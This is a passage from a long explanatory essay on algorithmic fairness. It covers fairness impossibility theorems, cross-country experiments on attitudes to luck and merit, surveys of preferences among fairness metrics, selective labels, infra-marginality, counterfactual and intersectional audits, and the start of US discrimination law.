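Finally, the conflict can disappear if the outcome isn't a yes or no. In an example adapted from Elzayn and Goldin, borrowers repay anything from none to all of a loan, with the amounts spread evenly. A program's only information is whether each person will repay more than half. It predicts 75% repayment for those who will and 25% for those who won't. Group A makes up 90% of the better payers and 10% of the worse ones, group B makes up the rest, and group membership has no other connection with repayment. Group A repays 70% on average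 and group B 30%, but the predictions are calibrated in both groups, and people who repay the same amount get the same prediction. This has little practical use, because it requires certainty about whether each borrower will repay more than half.

### What remains to be agreed

These theorems don't determine whether people can agree about fairness. Everyone in Broward County could accept the proofs and still agree that calibration matters most, or that equal error rates do. Even if the base rates were equal, people could disagree about whether to jail anyone because of a prediction.

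The theorems therefore pose little threat to people who believe fairness has one correct definition. They can't treat all the popular metrics as requirements of fairness, but most of them never wanted to. Pluralists can welcome the theorems as a reason to choose a different metric for each setting, but they have a problem when there are good reasons to use two conflicting metrics in the same setting. Bail may be an example, since both sides of the COMPAS dispute had good arguments.

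The theorems don't show that fairness is an essentially contested concept, though people sometimes cite them for this. The cheapest house is rarely the largest, but buyers don't conclude that nobody can agree on what "large" means. The theorems do show why engineers usually can't end the dispute by building a program that satisfies everyone, so any disagreement about priorities will remain.

For people who would rather agree on a procedure, the theorems are mainly useful for deciding which options to put to a vote. If a town voted to require both calibration and demographic parity when base rates differed, no bank could comply. Voters could instead use the accounting identity to see how much imbalance they would have to accept for a given improvement in calibration, but they would still need to decide whether the improvement was worth it.

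Critics of the search for a definition can point out that both exceptions to the 2016 theorem depend largely on things other than the choice of metric. One requires much better information, and the other requires equal base rates, which would probably take social reforms like those Green recommends. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". A court can also avoid the conflict by making decisions without predictions.

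## How far do people agree about fairness?

Despite the impossibility theorems, people could agree on which kind of fairness matters most. To find out whether they do, researchers have asked members of the public to divide money between strangers and to compare algorithms.

*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025; published in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, September 2026) reports the largest of these experiments. More than 65,000 people in 60 countries each decided how much two real workers should get.

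### Luck, merit and the cost of sharing

An early presentation by Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2020), also titled *Fairness Across the World*, describes the study's design. In 2018 the polling company Gallup surveyed a representative sample of at least 1,000 people in each country. Each participant heard about two workers who had done the same job on an online platform. One had received $6, adjusted for local prices, and the other nothing. The participant could leave the payments as they were, move some of the money, or make the two payments equal. The decision was real but cost the participant nothing, so selfishness shouldn't have affected it.

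Each participant faced one of three conditions, chosen at random. In the luck condition, a lottery had decided who got the $6. In the merit condition, the $6 had gone to the more productive worker. The third condition also used a lottery, but the loser received only half of any money taken from the winner.

| Choice | Luck and merit conditions | Costly condition | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the payments alone | $6 and $0 | $6 and $0 | 1 |
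| Move some of the money | $4.50 and $1.50 | $3.60 and $1.20 | 0.5 |
| Make the payments equal | $3 and $3 | $2 and $2 | 0 |

The last column gives the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. For two people, it equals the difference between their payments divided by the sum of the payments.

Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice* reports that participants left an average Gini coefficient of 0.366 in the luck condition, 0.678 in the merit condition and 0.417 in the costly one. Compared with the luck condition, merit raised the inequality people allowed by 85%, and the cost of sharing raised it by 14%. Mercer (2026) points out in *Merit or luck?* that the 85% figure doesn't mean that 85% of people supported unequal pay.

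Cost had a surprisingly small effect, given that equalising the payments in that condition destroyed a third of the money. Most participants seem to have cared much more about how the inequality arose than about such losses, which economists often treat as the main argument for tolerating inequality.

### Meritocrats, libertarians and egalitarians

The economists sorted people into three types. Egalitarians think inequality is unfair whether it reflects performance or luck. Meritocrats accept it when it reflects performance but not when it reflects luck. Libertarians, in a narrower sense than the political one, accept it in both cases. Rutar (2026), in *The world's inequality paradox*, reports that 37% of people worldwide were meritocrats, 37% were libertarians and 27% were egalitarians (figures are rounded).

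Nobody took part in more than one condition, so these are estimates for whole populations. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022) explain the method in *Attitudes to inequality*. Suppose that 30% of a country's participants accept inequality in the luck condition and 75% accept it in the merit condition. Then 30% of the population would count as libertarians, the 25% who equalise even in the merit condition as egalitarians, and the remaining 45% as meritocrats. This assumes that nobody who accepts inequality from luck would reject it from merit, which seems safe.

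The label "egalitarian" is less reliable. The more productive worker got all $6, however small their lead. Someone who thinks pay should be proportional to work might want to give $3.60 to a worker who did 60% of the job and $2.40 to the other. The closest option was an even split, so this person would have been labelled an egalitarian.

Countries differed mainly over luck. According to Rutar, Canada had the largest share of meritocrats (70%), followed by Australia (68%) and Italy (65%). Libertarians were most common in China (71%), Vietnam (64%) and Uganda (63%). Almås says in AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?* that the meritocratic view is found mainly in democratic countries that are richer, more equal and more individualistic.

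Norway and China were furthest apart. In the luck condition, a large majority of Norwegians equalised the payments, while a large majority of Chinese participants left them unchanged. Norwegians also reacted strongly to merit. In the 2020 presentation, only Canada, Australia and Portugal showed a bigger difference between the luck and merit conditions than Norway, and only India showed a smaller one than China. Tungodden, one of the four economists, concludes in Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* that Norway is meritocratic rather than egalitarian.

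### What it means to leave the money alone

A participant who left the $6 with the lottery winner may not have thought the result was fair. Belguise, Huang and Mo (2024) suspected that many Chinese participants were reluctant to interfere. They ran a similar experiment with students at elite universities in China and France, and varied how unequal the workers' payments were at the start. The Chinese students were more likely than the French students to leave the payments alone, whether the starting split was very unequal or fairly equal. Among those who did redistribute, the Chinese students also distinguished merit from luck. The second result is weak evidence, because excluding everyone who didn't redistribute also excludes any real libertarians.

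The way researchers present the choice also affects what people choose. In another experiment, making "no redistribution" a more prominent option raised the share of people who chose it from 12% to 38%. People in China also don't give libertarian answers when researchers ask them directly. In a survey described in *Inequality acceptance in China* (Urban, 2025), they called hard work and talent much fairer sources of inequality than luck. Tungodden adds that "luck" may not mean the same thing everywhere, because some cultures see meaning in everything that happens.

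Some people may also allow a result they think is unfair because they believe it does some good. NHH's *Fair or Unfair?* describes a study of more than 6,000 adults in Shanghai and Norway who made similar decisions about rewards for children. People in Shanghai tolerated more inequality and agreed more strongly that children should learn that life isn't always fair. In both places, people who believed this allowed more inequality. Science Norway quotes Tungodden as saying that Chinese five-year-olds accept inequality from luck almost as much as Chinese adults do, but in this study adults made the decisions.

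So the world is probably less divided about luck than the shares of the three types suggest. But the whole gap between Norway and China would be hard to explain away. A substantial minority in every country also disagreed with the most common view, even in Canada, where three in ten people were not meritocrats.

### Small societies and children

In a study published in 2001, Joseph Henrich and colleagues had people in 15 small-scale societies, including hunters, herders and farmers, play the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. A purely selfish second player would accept any positive amount, so a purely selfish proposer would offer almost nothing.

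In the ultimatum game, one player offers another a share of a sum of money, and both get nothing if the offer is rejected. Henrich and colleagues found that none of the 15 small-scale societies they studied behaved as pure self-interest would predict, but average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. They found that offers depended on how much a society traded in markets and how much its people gained from cooperating, while players' individual characteristics did not predict them. The game doesn't measure fairness alone, since a selfish player may offer half for fear of rejection.

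Children show a similar mixture of agreement and variation. Peter Blake and colleagues (2015) studied 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in seven countries. One child in each pair could accept a division of sweets or reject it, which left both with nothing. By middle childhood, children in all seven countries rejected divisions that gave them less than their partner. Older children also began to reject divisions that gave them more, but only in Canada, the United States and Uganda. People almost everywhere seem to object to getting less than others, but whether they also object to getting more may depend more on upbringing.

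Ideas about merit also change with age. In a Norwegian study that Almås and colleagues describe, most children in the fifth grade were egalitarians, but from the seventh grade onwards most were meritocrats. The study can't show whether the older children had matured or had learned the idea from schools that reward performance.

### What people think of fairness metrics

None of these experiments involved a prediction or a protected group, so we can't infer from them which fairness metric the participants would choose. Surveys about metrics are much smaller, and two well-known ones from 2019 seem to conflict.

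Megha Srivastava, Hoda Heidari and Andreas Krause showed participants sets of invented people, with details such as race and sex, along with what two algorithms had predicted about each person and what had really happened. Participants chose which algorithm was more discriminatory. After a series of these choices, the researchers worked out which fairness metric best matched each participant's answers. The candidates were demographic parity, equal overall error rates, equal false negative rates, and equal shares of wrong flags, which amounts to predictive parity. Demographic parity matched best for predictions of both crime and skin cancer. It still did when the researchers explained the other metrics and made them easier to compare.

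Nripsuta Saxena and colleagues asked people how to divide $50,000 between two loan applicants who differed in how likely they were to repay. They could give everything to the more reliable applicant, give each half, or divide the money in proportion to the applicants' repayment rates. With rates of 100% and 20%, proportional division would give them about $41,700 and $8,300. People tended to prefer this division, which the researchers called "calibrated fairness".

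Calibrated fairness is closer to Broome's idea that fairness satisfies claims in proportion to their strength, and it only works because money can be divided. Despite its name, it is not the same as calibration within groups. Srivastava's participants also compared groups after the outcomes were known, while Saxena's compared two individuals before anyone knew who would repay, so a person could choose the most popular answer in both studies without contradicting themselves.

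The conflict with the EARN experiment, in which nobody put demographic parity first, is harder to explain. Its participants had studied the metrics with a researcher before they chose. Perhaps demographic parity appeals to people until they think about who is qualified, but the samples and tasks are too different to be sure.

People may also rate metrics they don't understand. Debjani Saha and colleagues (2020) explained demographic parity and two rules about error rates to members of the public and tested whether they could apply each one. Comprehension varied widely, and people who understood a rule better tended to like it less. High approval of a metric in a survey may therefore partly reflect misunderstanding.

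When people can choose freely, they often want something that isn't on the list. Luo and colleagues later asked 30 potential borrowers to decide how to assess the fairness of a credit program. The borrowers wanted to compare groups defined by many traits that the law doesn't protect, adapted the metrics to particular circumstances, and often set stricter limits than experts do.

### Disagreement about facts

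Two people can share an idea of fairness and still disagree about whether a particular inequality is fair. *Why do we disagree about economic inequality?* (Folkestad, 2026) summarises Cappelen and Tungodden's argument that this explains much of the political conflict over inequality. Two meritocrats will disagree about taxing the rich if one thinks people usually get rich by working hard and the other thinks they usually get rich by having rich parents.

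The global study also asked about such beliefs, and on average people thought luck did more than merit to cause inequality. In the 2020 presentation by Almås and colleagues, people's beliefs about the causes of inequality were uncorrelated with the choices they made about the workers, but both helped to predict whether they wanted the government to reduce inequality. So disagreements about facts and disagreements about values are separate, and both matter.

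It can be hard to tell whether people disagree about what is fair or about what the evidence shows. Cappelen, de Haan and Tungodden studied people who had incomplete information about why one person had earned more than another. They found that a meritocrat who reasons badly about the evidence can act like an egalitarian or a libertarian. A meritocrat who ignores a sign that one worker performed better will split the money equally, as an egalitarian would. If luck usually decides who gets paid, a meritocrat who forgets this may read too much into the same sign and let the winner keep everything, as a libertarian would.

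Gabriel Lima and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,193 people about algorithms used in hiring and criminal justice. People of every political leaning and racial identity liked algorithms that ignored demographic groups and condemned those that favoured privileged groups. They disagreed about algorithms that favoured groups marginalised in the past. Liberals and racial minorities rated these about as highly as algorithms that ignored groups, while conservatives and members of the racial majority rated them as badly as algorithms that favoured the privileged. They were divided partly because they disagreed about who, if anyone, is marginalised.

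Beliefs about causes also mattered in a study published in March 2026. Its 85 participants accepted an algorithm that was less accurate for one group than for another when they thought the difference had a legitimate cause.

Suppose the outcome in the two-group example is defaulting on a loan, so 50% of group A and 20% of group B default. One person thinks people in A borrow more carelessly. Another thinks employers underpay them. A third thinks the bank records their late payments more strictly. All three could be meritocrats, but they would probably disagree about whether the bank should approve both groups at the same rate. Researchers could settle much of this disagreement by studying wages and the bank's records.

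Agreeing on the facts wouldn't settle every disagreement about fairness. Even if everyone agreed that people in group A default more because they earn less, and earn less because their schools were worse, some would say the bank should judge applicants as they are now and others that it should make allowances for their disadvantages. The merit condition raises a similar problem, because the more productive worker may just have been born with quicker hands. Whether talent counts as merit or luck is a question about values, though it can look like one about facts.

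### Whether a survey could justify a definition

Even if most people in every future survey chose the same metric, it wouldn't follow that fairness requires it. Most people in a country can be wrong about fairness, as many people were when they thought it fair that only men could vote. Some relativists would accept that giving everything to a lottery winner is fair in China and unfair in Norway because most people in each country think so, but most other people would want a better reason.

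Surveys are more useful for finding out what the word "fair" means, since meaning depends on how people use words. A philosopher whose definition contradicts nearly everyone's judgment of simple cases may have defined something other than fairness. Eva and Hu disagreed about whether a program that scored drivers by their credit records was fair, and each relied on their own judgment. Asking a thousand people would at least show whether Eva's or Hu's judgment was unusual. But they would need to understand the case, and Saha's results suggest that many wouldn't.

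Public agreement matters in another way when a government chooses a rule, because a court that uses a metric most citizens reject will have trouble defending its decisions to them, even if the metric is the right one. For this purpose, people only have to accept the rule, whatever their reasons.

The evidence so far gives some support to the view that fairness is fundamentally contested, since three different ideas of fair pay each have many supporters even when everyone has the same facts. But participants in the global study never had to answer one another's arguments, so nobody knows how many would have changed their minds if they had.

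Pluralists can point to the large effect of merit, which shows that the circumstances of a case change many people's judgments. They have more trouble explaining the 63% of people who were libertarians or egalitarians and so, by definition, would give the same answer whether the cause was luck or merit. Walzer hoped that the members of a society would share an understanding of how to distribute each good, but at least for pay, many of them don't.

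The surveys don't refute the view that one definition of fairness is correct, because defenders of that view never said that most people knew the definition. The surveys also don't show whether people would accept a procedure instead of a definition, because the workers' payments came from a lottery or a contest that nobody had reason to think was rigged.

These findings do support Sunstein's claim that people can agree on a verdict without agreeing on a theory. In most of the 60 countries, the most common view was that the gap between rich and poor is unfair and that the government should reduce it. The United States was the most striking exception. Similarly, the participants in Lima's study disagreed about politics but agreed about algorithms that favour the privileged. A court could therefore expect wide support for a rule against raising anyone's risk score because of their race, but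 much less for a rule about what to do when base rates differ between groups.

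## Can anyone know whether a decision was fair?

Suppose everyone in a county agreed on a definition of fairness, such as equal error rates or a ban on raising anyone's risk score because of their race. It could still be hard to find out whether a given decision met that definition, even with full access to the program and its records.

### When nobody sees the outcome

When a bank refuses a loan, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether that person would have broken the law if released. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which people have a recorded outcome, or "label".

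In the two-group example, suppose the outcome is defaulting on a loan and the bank refuses everyone the system flags. In fact, 100 of the 400 people it refuses in group A would have repaid, and so would 40 of the 160 in group B. But the bank can't know either number. Its records contain only the first three rows of this table, and the last two rows show what they allow it to infer:

| | Group A | Group B |
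|---|---|---|
| Refused | 400 | 160 |
| Accepted and repaid | 400 | 760 |
| Accepted and defaulted | 200 | 80 |
| Possible false positive rate | 0% to 50% | 0% to 17% |
| Possible false negative rate | 33% to 100% | 33% to 100% |

If everyone the bank refused would have defaulted, the false positive rate is zero in both groups. If they would all have repaid, it is 50% in A and 17% in B. If only those refused in B would have repaid, it is higher in B than in A. So the bank can't tell whether it meets the standard of equal error rates. It can check demographic parity, because that doesn't depend on outcomes, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out.

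Testing a program only on the people who were accepted can be misleading. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, studied 7,414 applications for personal loans at an Australian bank, which had funded 44.9% of them. They used patterns in the data to simulate a funding decision and a repayment outcome for every applicant, so they knew the outcomes even for applicants who weren't funded in the simulation. For every method they tried, the gap in predicted risk between applicants from poorer areas and other applicants looked smaller when they examined only the funded loans. ProPublica's COMPAS data are similarly incomplete, because they leave out defendants who stayed in jail.

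The usual remedy is to assume that refused applicants would have behaved like accepted applicants with the same records. This assumption fails if a loan officer noticed something that isn't in the records. It also fails if the bank never lends to certain kinds of people, because then there is nobody to compare them with. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that this second problem is common, because the people officials find easiest to refuse never enter the data.

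Courts offer a better remedy when they assign judges to cases roughly at random. Suppose that among defendants released by judges who release 70%, 20% miss court or are rearrested. The figure is 22% for judges who release 80% and 24% for those who release 90%. Since all the judges see similar defendants, a researcher could estimate that the figure would be about 26% if everyone were released.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, applied a more elaborate version of this method in New York City. They found that a conventional algorithm gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points (8%) higher than those of white defendants who were equally likely to miss court or be rearrested if released. Their own algorithm removed this gap and was more accurate, with a mean squared error 12.1% lower. The method depends on the trend among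 lenient judges continuing up to a judge who releases everybody, and it estimates averages rather than any one defendant's missing outcome.

A bank's records can sometimes show that it could do better, even without assumptions about the people it refused. For such cases, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) explain in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* how to construct an alternative program that makes fewer errors in both groups and is no further from demographic parity, whatever the refused applicants would have done.

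### When the records measure the wrong thing

An algorithm can also accurately predict a recorded outcome that is a poor substitute for what matters. The best-known case is a US health algorithm that Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* in 2019. Hospitals used it to choose patients for a program that gave extra care to people with complex needs. Patients who scored in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered others who scored in roughly the top half.

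The algorithm didn't use race, and its scores predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, for instance, Black patients cost an average of $5,147 the following year and white patients $4,995. But hospitals and insurers spent about $1,800 less a year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions, so Black patients were sicker at the same score. At the score where patients qualified automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes the algorithm as "competently predicting the wrong thing". Its scores were roughly calibrated for cost but badly miscalibrated for health.

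People often misinterpret one figure from this study. Ragnedda and Ruiu, for example, write that a closer measure of need would have raised Black patients' share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure comes from a simulation in which Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally sick. A real program can't do this, because it has to predict patients' health before anyone has observed it. When the researchers trained new programs, Black patients made up 14.1% of the top group if the program predicted cost and 26.7% if it predicted chronic conditions. Predicting chronic conditions instead of cost nearly doubled their share, but left it well below the simulation's 46.5%.

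Diagnoses are also an imperfect measure of health, since people who see doctors less often may have unrecorded conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore looked at blood tests and blood pressure, and again found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Researchers who study crime have no comparable measurement for offences that never led to an arrest.

The hospitals assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most from extra care. If some less sick patients would benefit more, even a hospital with perfect health records would have to decide whether the program is for the sickest patients or for those it would help most.

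### When one standard gives unequal results

Even if the records are complete and measure the right thing, unequal results may not mean that anyone was treated unequally, as Hedden's coin case showed, and unequal treatment may not show up in the results.

A hypothetical bank knows exactly how likely each applicant is to repay. It has 100 applicants from each of two towns. In Town X, 25 have a 90% chance of repaying, 25 have a 70% chance and 50 have a 40% chance. In Town Y, 50 have an 80% chance and 50 have a 70% chance. A fair bank would lend to everyone whose chance is at least 60%, while a biased bank would use that standard in Town X but require 75% in Town Y.

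| | Town X, either bank | Town Y, fair bank | Town Y, biased bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants accepted | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Accepted applicants who repay | 80% | 75% | 80% |
| Applicants who would repay but are refused | 33% | 0% | 47% |
| Applicants who would not repay but are accepted | 25% | 100% | 40% |

The biased bank refuses people in Y who have a 70% chance of repaying, while lending to people in X with the same chance. Yet it looks fairer on every row of the table. It accepts the same share of applicants in each town, borrowers from both towns repay equally often, and its error rates differ less between the towns.

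Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality. Group averages include many people who are nowhere near the cut-off, whereas a difference in standards affects only people close to it. A better test would compare borderline cases. The least reliable people the biased bank accepts have a 70% chance of repaying in X and an 80% chance in Y, so the bank holds Y to a higher standard. But a real bank has only estimates of these chances, and the estimates may be biased. Comparing refused applicants would also reveal the double standard, since 70% of those in Y would have repaid compared with 40% in X, but nobody can observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

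Differences in accuracy can be just as ambiguous. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine programs that detect cancer correctly 88% of the time in one racial group and 78% in another, with three times as much training data for the first group. The disease might be harder to detect in the second group, or the hospital might have collected too little data about it. The two accuracy figures don't show which explanation is right, but collecting more data from the second group would help test them.

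### Whether she would have been hired if she were a man

A test of counterfactual fairness would require rerunning a hiring decision with the applicant's race or sex changed. Nobody can do that, but researchers can do something similar with invented applicants. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers made-up résumés with randomly assigned names. *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (2026), which reanalyses their 4,870 résumés, gives a callback rate of 9.65% for white-sounding names and 6.45% for Black-sounding ones. Because the names were assigned at random, differences in qualifications can't explain the gap.

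A name reflects only a small part of how race or sex affects a person's life, as Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus point out in an article that Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a course reader. Researchers can change few other aspects so easily, so Kusner and Loftus warn that experiments that change only names can underestimate discrimination. To go further, a researcher has to imagine changing a woman's sex and decide which other things to hold fixed. If her résumé includes a women's chess club and two years at home with a baby, it isn't obvious what to put in the male version.

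Hu and Kohler-Hausmann raise a more basic problem in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). A typical causal model treats sex as one item in a diagram, with arrows leading from it to things like career plans, choice of university department and an employer's preference for men. This works only if a researcher can change one of these links and leave the others as they are. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that such links are part of what sex is in our society, not just effects of it. They compare sex to religion. Being Catholic doesn't cause someone to hold Catholic beliefs and go to Mass, because the beliefs and practices are part of what being Catholic means. If this argument is right, someone who removes these links to isolate the effect of sex is no longer studying sex as we know it.

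Defenders of counterfactual tests can reply that they don't need to change anyone's sex or race. The résumé experiment changed only a signal of race, and we know what it means for an employer to read the same résumé with a different name. Whether employers respond to that signal is a factual question, even if there is no fact about who the applicant would have been had their race been different. This seems right, and it means the test still works for the most familiar kind of discrimination. The test is less useful for a program that never sees names but does see gaps in employment, which sex has already influenced.

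*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a method that estimates how far features that stand in for sex or race shift the score a program gives each person. In a standard dataset of adults' incomes, these features raised men's scores by an average of 7.5 points and lowered women's by 8.0. The researchers checked their estimates by confirming that the averages fitted the gap between men's and women's selection rates. But the averages would be the same if the method had swapped the estimates for two women, so this check can't confirm that either woman's estimate is right.

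In 2023 the philosopher Fabian Beigang proposed another approach, which is to match real people from different groups who are alike in relevant ways and compare only the matched people. In Lippert-Rasmussen's hiring case, a researcher could match applicants by whether they are qualified, which would give 20 qualified and 320 unqualified people of each sex. Among these, the committee would approve 50 men and 50 women, including 18 qualified people of each sex, so its error rates and the reliability of its approvals would be the same for men and women. Among all the applicants, however, 84% of the approved men were qualified but only 27% of the approved women.

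Matching avoids imaginary people and removes the conflict between the metrics. But it leaves out 160 qualified men and 160 unqualified women, who have no match because of past discrimination. The researcher also has to decide which similarities are relevant, which is what people originally disagreed about. Fleisher adds, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, that matching relies on idealised assumptions that real cases often don't meet.

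### Which groups to compare

A program can treat men and women alike, and Black and white people alike, and still treat Black women badly. Suppose 400 qualified people apply for jobs, 100 from each combination of race and sex:

| Qualified applicants accepted | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 60% |
| White | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 60% |
| Both races | 60% | 60% | 60% |

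A program can reject 60% of qualified Black women and only 20% of qualified Black men even though an auditor who compares the sexes, and then the races, finds no difference in rejection rates among qualified people. Castro and Loi use a case like this in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness* to argue that equal rates for large groups don't give the people in them equal chances.

In *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment*, Stewart (2022) proves that this can happen with the usual fairness criteria. He also proves that removing a form of bias between one set of groups can make it impossible to remove between another set, even if approximate equality is enough. Suppose men and women have the same base rate, but young and old people have different ones. A score might then be calibrated and have balanced errors between the sexes, but by the 2016 theorem on risk scores, it can't achieve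 both between the age groups unless it predicts perfectly.

An auditor could check every combination of traits, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 groups, so a sample of 2,000 people would have an average of about two in each. Some of those groups would show large gaps by chance.

More data would help with that, but not with deciding which groups matter. Stewart borrows an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a dictator persecutes people born between nine and ten in the morning. Nobody now audits programs for bias by hour of birth, but under that dictator such audits would be important. Therefore, no list of protected groups can be complete for every society.

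### From a group to one person

Even if an auditor solved all these problems and found that a program was unfair to group A, a member of A whom the program flagged would not know whether it had wronged her. In the two-group example, the program wrongly flags 100 people in A. If A had the same false positive rate as B, it would wrongly flag only 25. The gap between the two rates therefore accounts for 75 of the 100 errors, but nobody can tell which 75.

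Knowing what a person later did doesn't settle the matter either. Brisha Borden had no new charges two years after COMPAS gave her an 8. The score could still have been reasonable, because even if 70% of people with that score are rearrested, 30% are not, and she could be one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts such predictions with face recognition on a phone, where each result is right or wrong because the person holding the phone either is or isn't its owner.

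A decision can also depend on which program the employer chose. Engineers can often build several programs that are about equally accurate overall but give different results for the same person, which is called model multiplicity or the Rashomon effect. Two programs that each classify 800 of 1,000 applicants correctly could give different results for as many as 400 of them. An applicant rejected under one program might have got the job if the employer had bought the other. She might call that bad luck rather than unfairness, since the employer had to choose some program. Her complaint would be stronger if an equally accurate program that treated her group better had been available.

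Coston and colleagues looked for such alternatives to COMPAS. They considered simple models that used only a defendant's age and number of earlier offences, and kept those whose prediction errors were within about 1% of COMPAS's. They then compared average scores for Black and white defendants:

| Black average minus white average, in percentage points | Smallest, among similar models | Largest, among similar models | COMPAS |
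|---|---|---|---|
| All defendants | −6.0 | 12.0 | 19.4 |
| Defendants rearrested | 4.9 | 12.5 | 15.6 |
| Defendants not rearrested | 4.4 | 11.7 | 17.4 |

COMPAS had larger gaps than any of these models, which is good evidence that much of its gap was avoidable, though the data leave out jailed defendants, which weakens that evidence a little. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Lazar and Stone would call a program unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it for that group without placing an unreasonable burden on others. Comparing a program with others is a good way to test it against a standard like this, but the comparison doesn't show which defendants COMPAS scored too harshly.

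### What better data could settle

A bank could learn about its missing outcomes by lending to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. It would lose money on some of the loans but find out how many people it had been turning away needlessly. Courts are unlikely to release dangerous defendants for research, so they will probably have to rely on differences between judges. Better estimates of each applicant's risk would also make infra-marginality less of a problem, because auditors could compare people near the cut-off.

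Even perfect records would leave some questions about fairness open, though more information may change how people answer them. Records can show who is sick, but not whether a hospital should help the sickest people or those who would benefit most. They also can't determine which groups deserve protection, or which parts of a woman's life to hold fixed when we imagine her as a man.

People can only partly check whether a single decision was fair. A bank could run an applicant's details through a hundred equally accurate programs. If 95 refused her, she would have less reason to think the refusal was arbitrary than if only five did. But she would still not know whether she would have repaid the loan.

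### Fairness metrics as evidence

Fleisher thinks metrics are still useful if people treat them as evidence of fairness or unfairness, not as definitions. He compares them to fingerprints on a murder weapon, which are evidence against a suspect even though a murderer can wear gloves and an innocent person's prints can be on a stolen knife. Similarly, a gap between groups can be evidence of unfairness even though some fair programs have gaps and some unfair ones don't.

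One of his examples is a city deciding which houses need their lead paint removed or sealed. The work costs little compared with the harm of poisoning a child, so the program recommends it for every house by giving each the top score of 10. Black families' houses are more likely to contain lead, so a score of 10 means a higher risk for Black families than for white families, and calibration fails. But every family gets the help it needs, and nobody has a complaint. Once we know how the program works, the failure of calibration is no longer evidence of unfairness.

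How much a gap proves depends on how often fair and unfair programs would each produce it. As an invented example, suppose we think a lender is as likely to be fair as unfair, and that 80% of unfair lenders would show a gap this large. If only 10% of fair lenders would also show one, finding the gap should raise our estimate of the chance that this lender is unfair from 50% to 89%. If 60% of fair lenders would, because of infra-marginality or different base rates, that estimate should rise only to 57%.

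Fleisher's account still requires moral judgement. Before looking at a program's results, people have to decide what results a fair program would produce, given the facts and what they think those affected are owed. Fleisher thinks that in a fair justice system, Black and white defendants would have roughly equal false positive rates, and that equal rates matter more than calibration in bail decisions. He therefore takes COMPAS's unequal rates as strong evidence of unfairness. Someone who agrees with Long would expect unequal rates even from a fair score, because the base rates differ. Fleisher can answer that the difference in base rates is evidence of past injustice. That is a good answer, but it makes the unequal false positive rates stronger evidence of unfairness in American society than in the software.

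He also warns against removing evidence of a problem without fixing the problem. If Northpointe raised white defendants' scores until the false positive rates matched, the court would no longer see a difference in those rates, but the problem that the difference had pointed to would remain.

The law professor Deborah Hellman defended a related view in 2020, that a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives suggests unfairness but isn't unfair in itself. It suggests unfairness because the ratio may reveal how a decision-maker weighs one kind of mistake against the other. For example, a court that worries more about jailing harmless white people than harmless Black people might accept releasing more white defendants who go on to reoffend.

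ProPublica's counts show such a difference. COMPAS wrongly labeled 805 Black defendants medium or high risk and 532 low risk, a ratio of about three to two. For white defendants, the numbers were 349 and 461, or about three to four. In the two-group example, by contrast, both groups have one wrong flag for every two missed people, although the false positive rate is four times as high in A. Dividing the false positive rate by the false negative rate, instead of dividing the numbers of mistakes, would give a ratio four times as high in A, so even this test depends on a choice about how to count.

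In Hedden's coin example, the ratio is three times as high in one room as in the other, although nobody cares less about the people in either, so the ratio can only be a clue. A judge who learned that the ratio also differs in COMPAS would have good reason to ask Northpointe why, but would need the explanation before deciding that the score was unfair.

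## Which definitions the law has adopted

Judges have to decide discrimination cases even if no one has agreed on a definition of fairness. If the law has adopted a definition, people could follow it without thinking it correct. The United States and the European Union each recognise two kinds of discrimination, one about how people are treated and one about unequal results. Neither has adopted a fairness metric as the test of whether a decision is lawful, though a US guideline from 1978 comes close.

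### Treatment and impact in American law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to treat people worse because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Lawyers call this disparate treatment. Since 1991 the act has also forbidden employers to adjust test scores or set different pass marks by race or sex, even to help a group that has suffered discrimination.

The philosopher Hedden was inclined to let a predictor take account of people's groups if calibration required it, but a US employer who adjusted applicants' scores by group for that purpose would very probably break the law.

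The other kind, disparate impact, occurs when a neutral rule excludes more of one group without an adequate justification. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and neither had much to do with job performance. The Court held that a lack of intent to discriminate was no defence.

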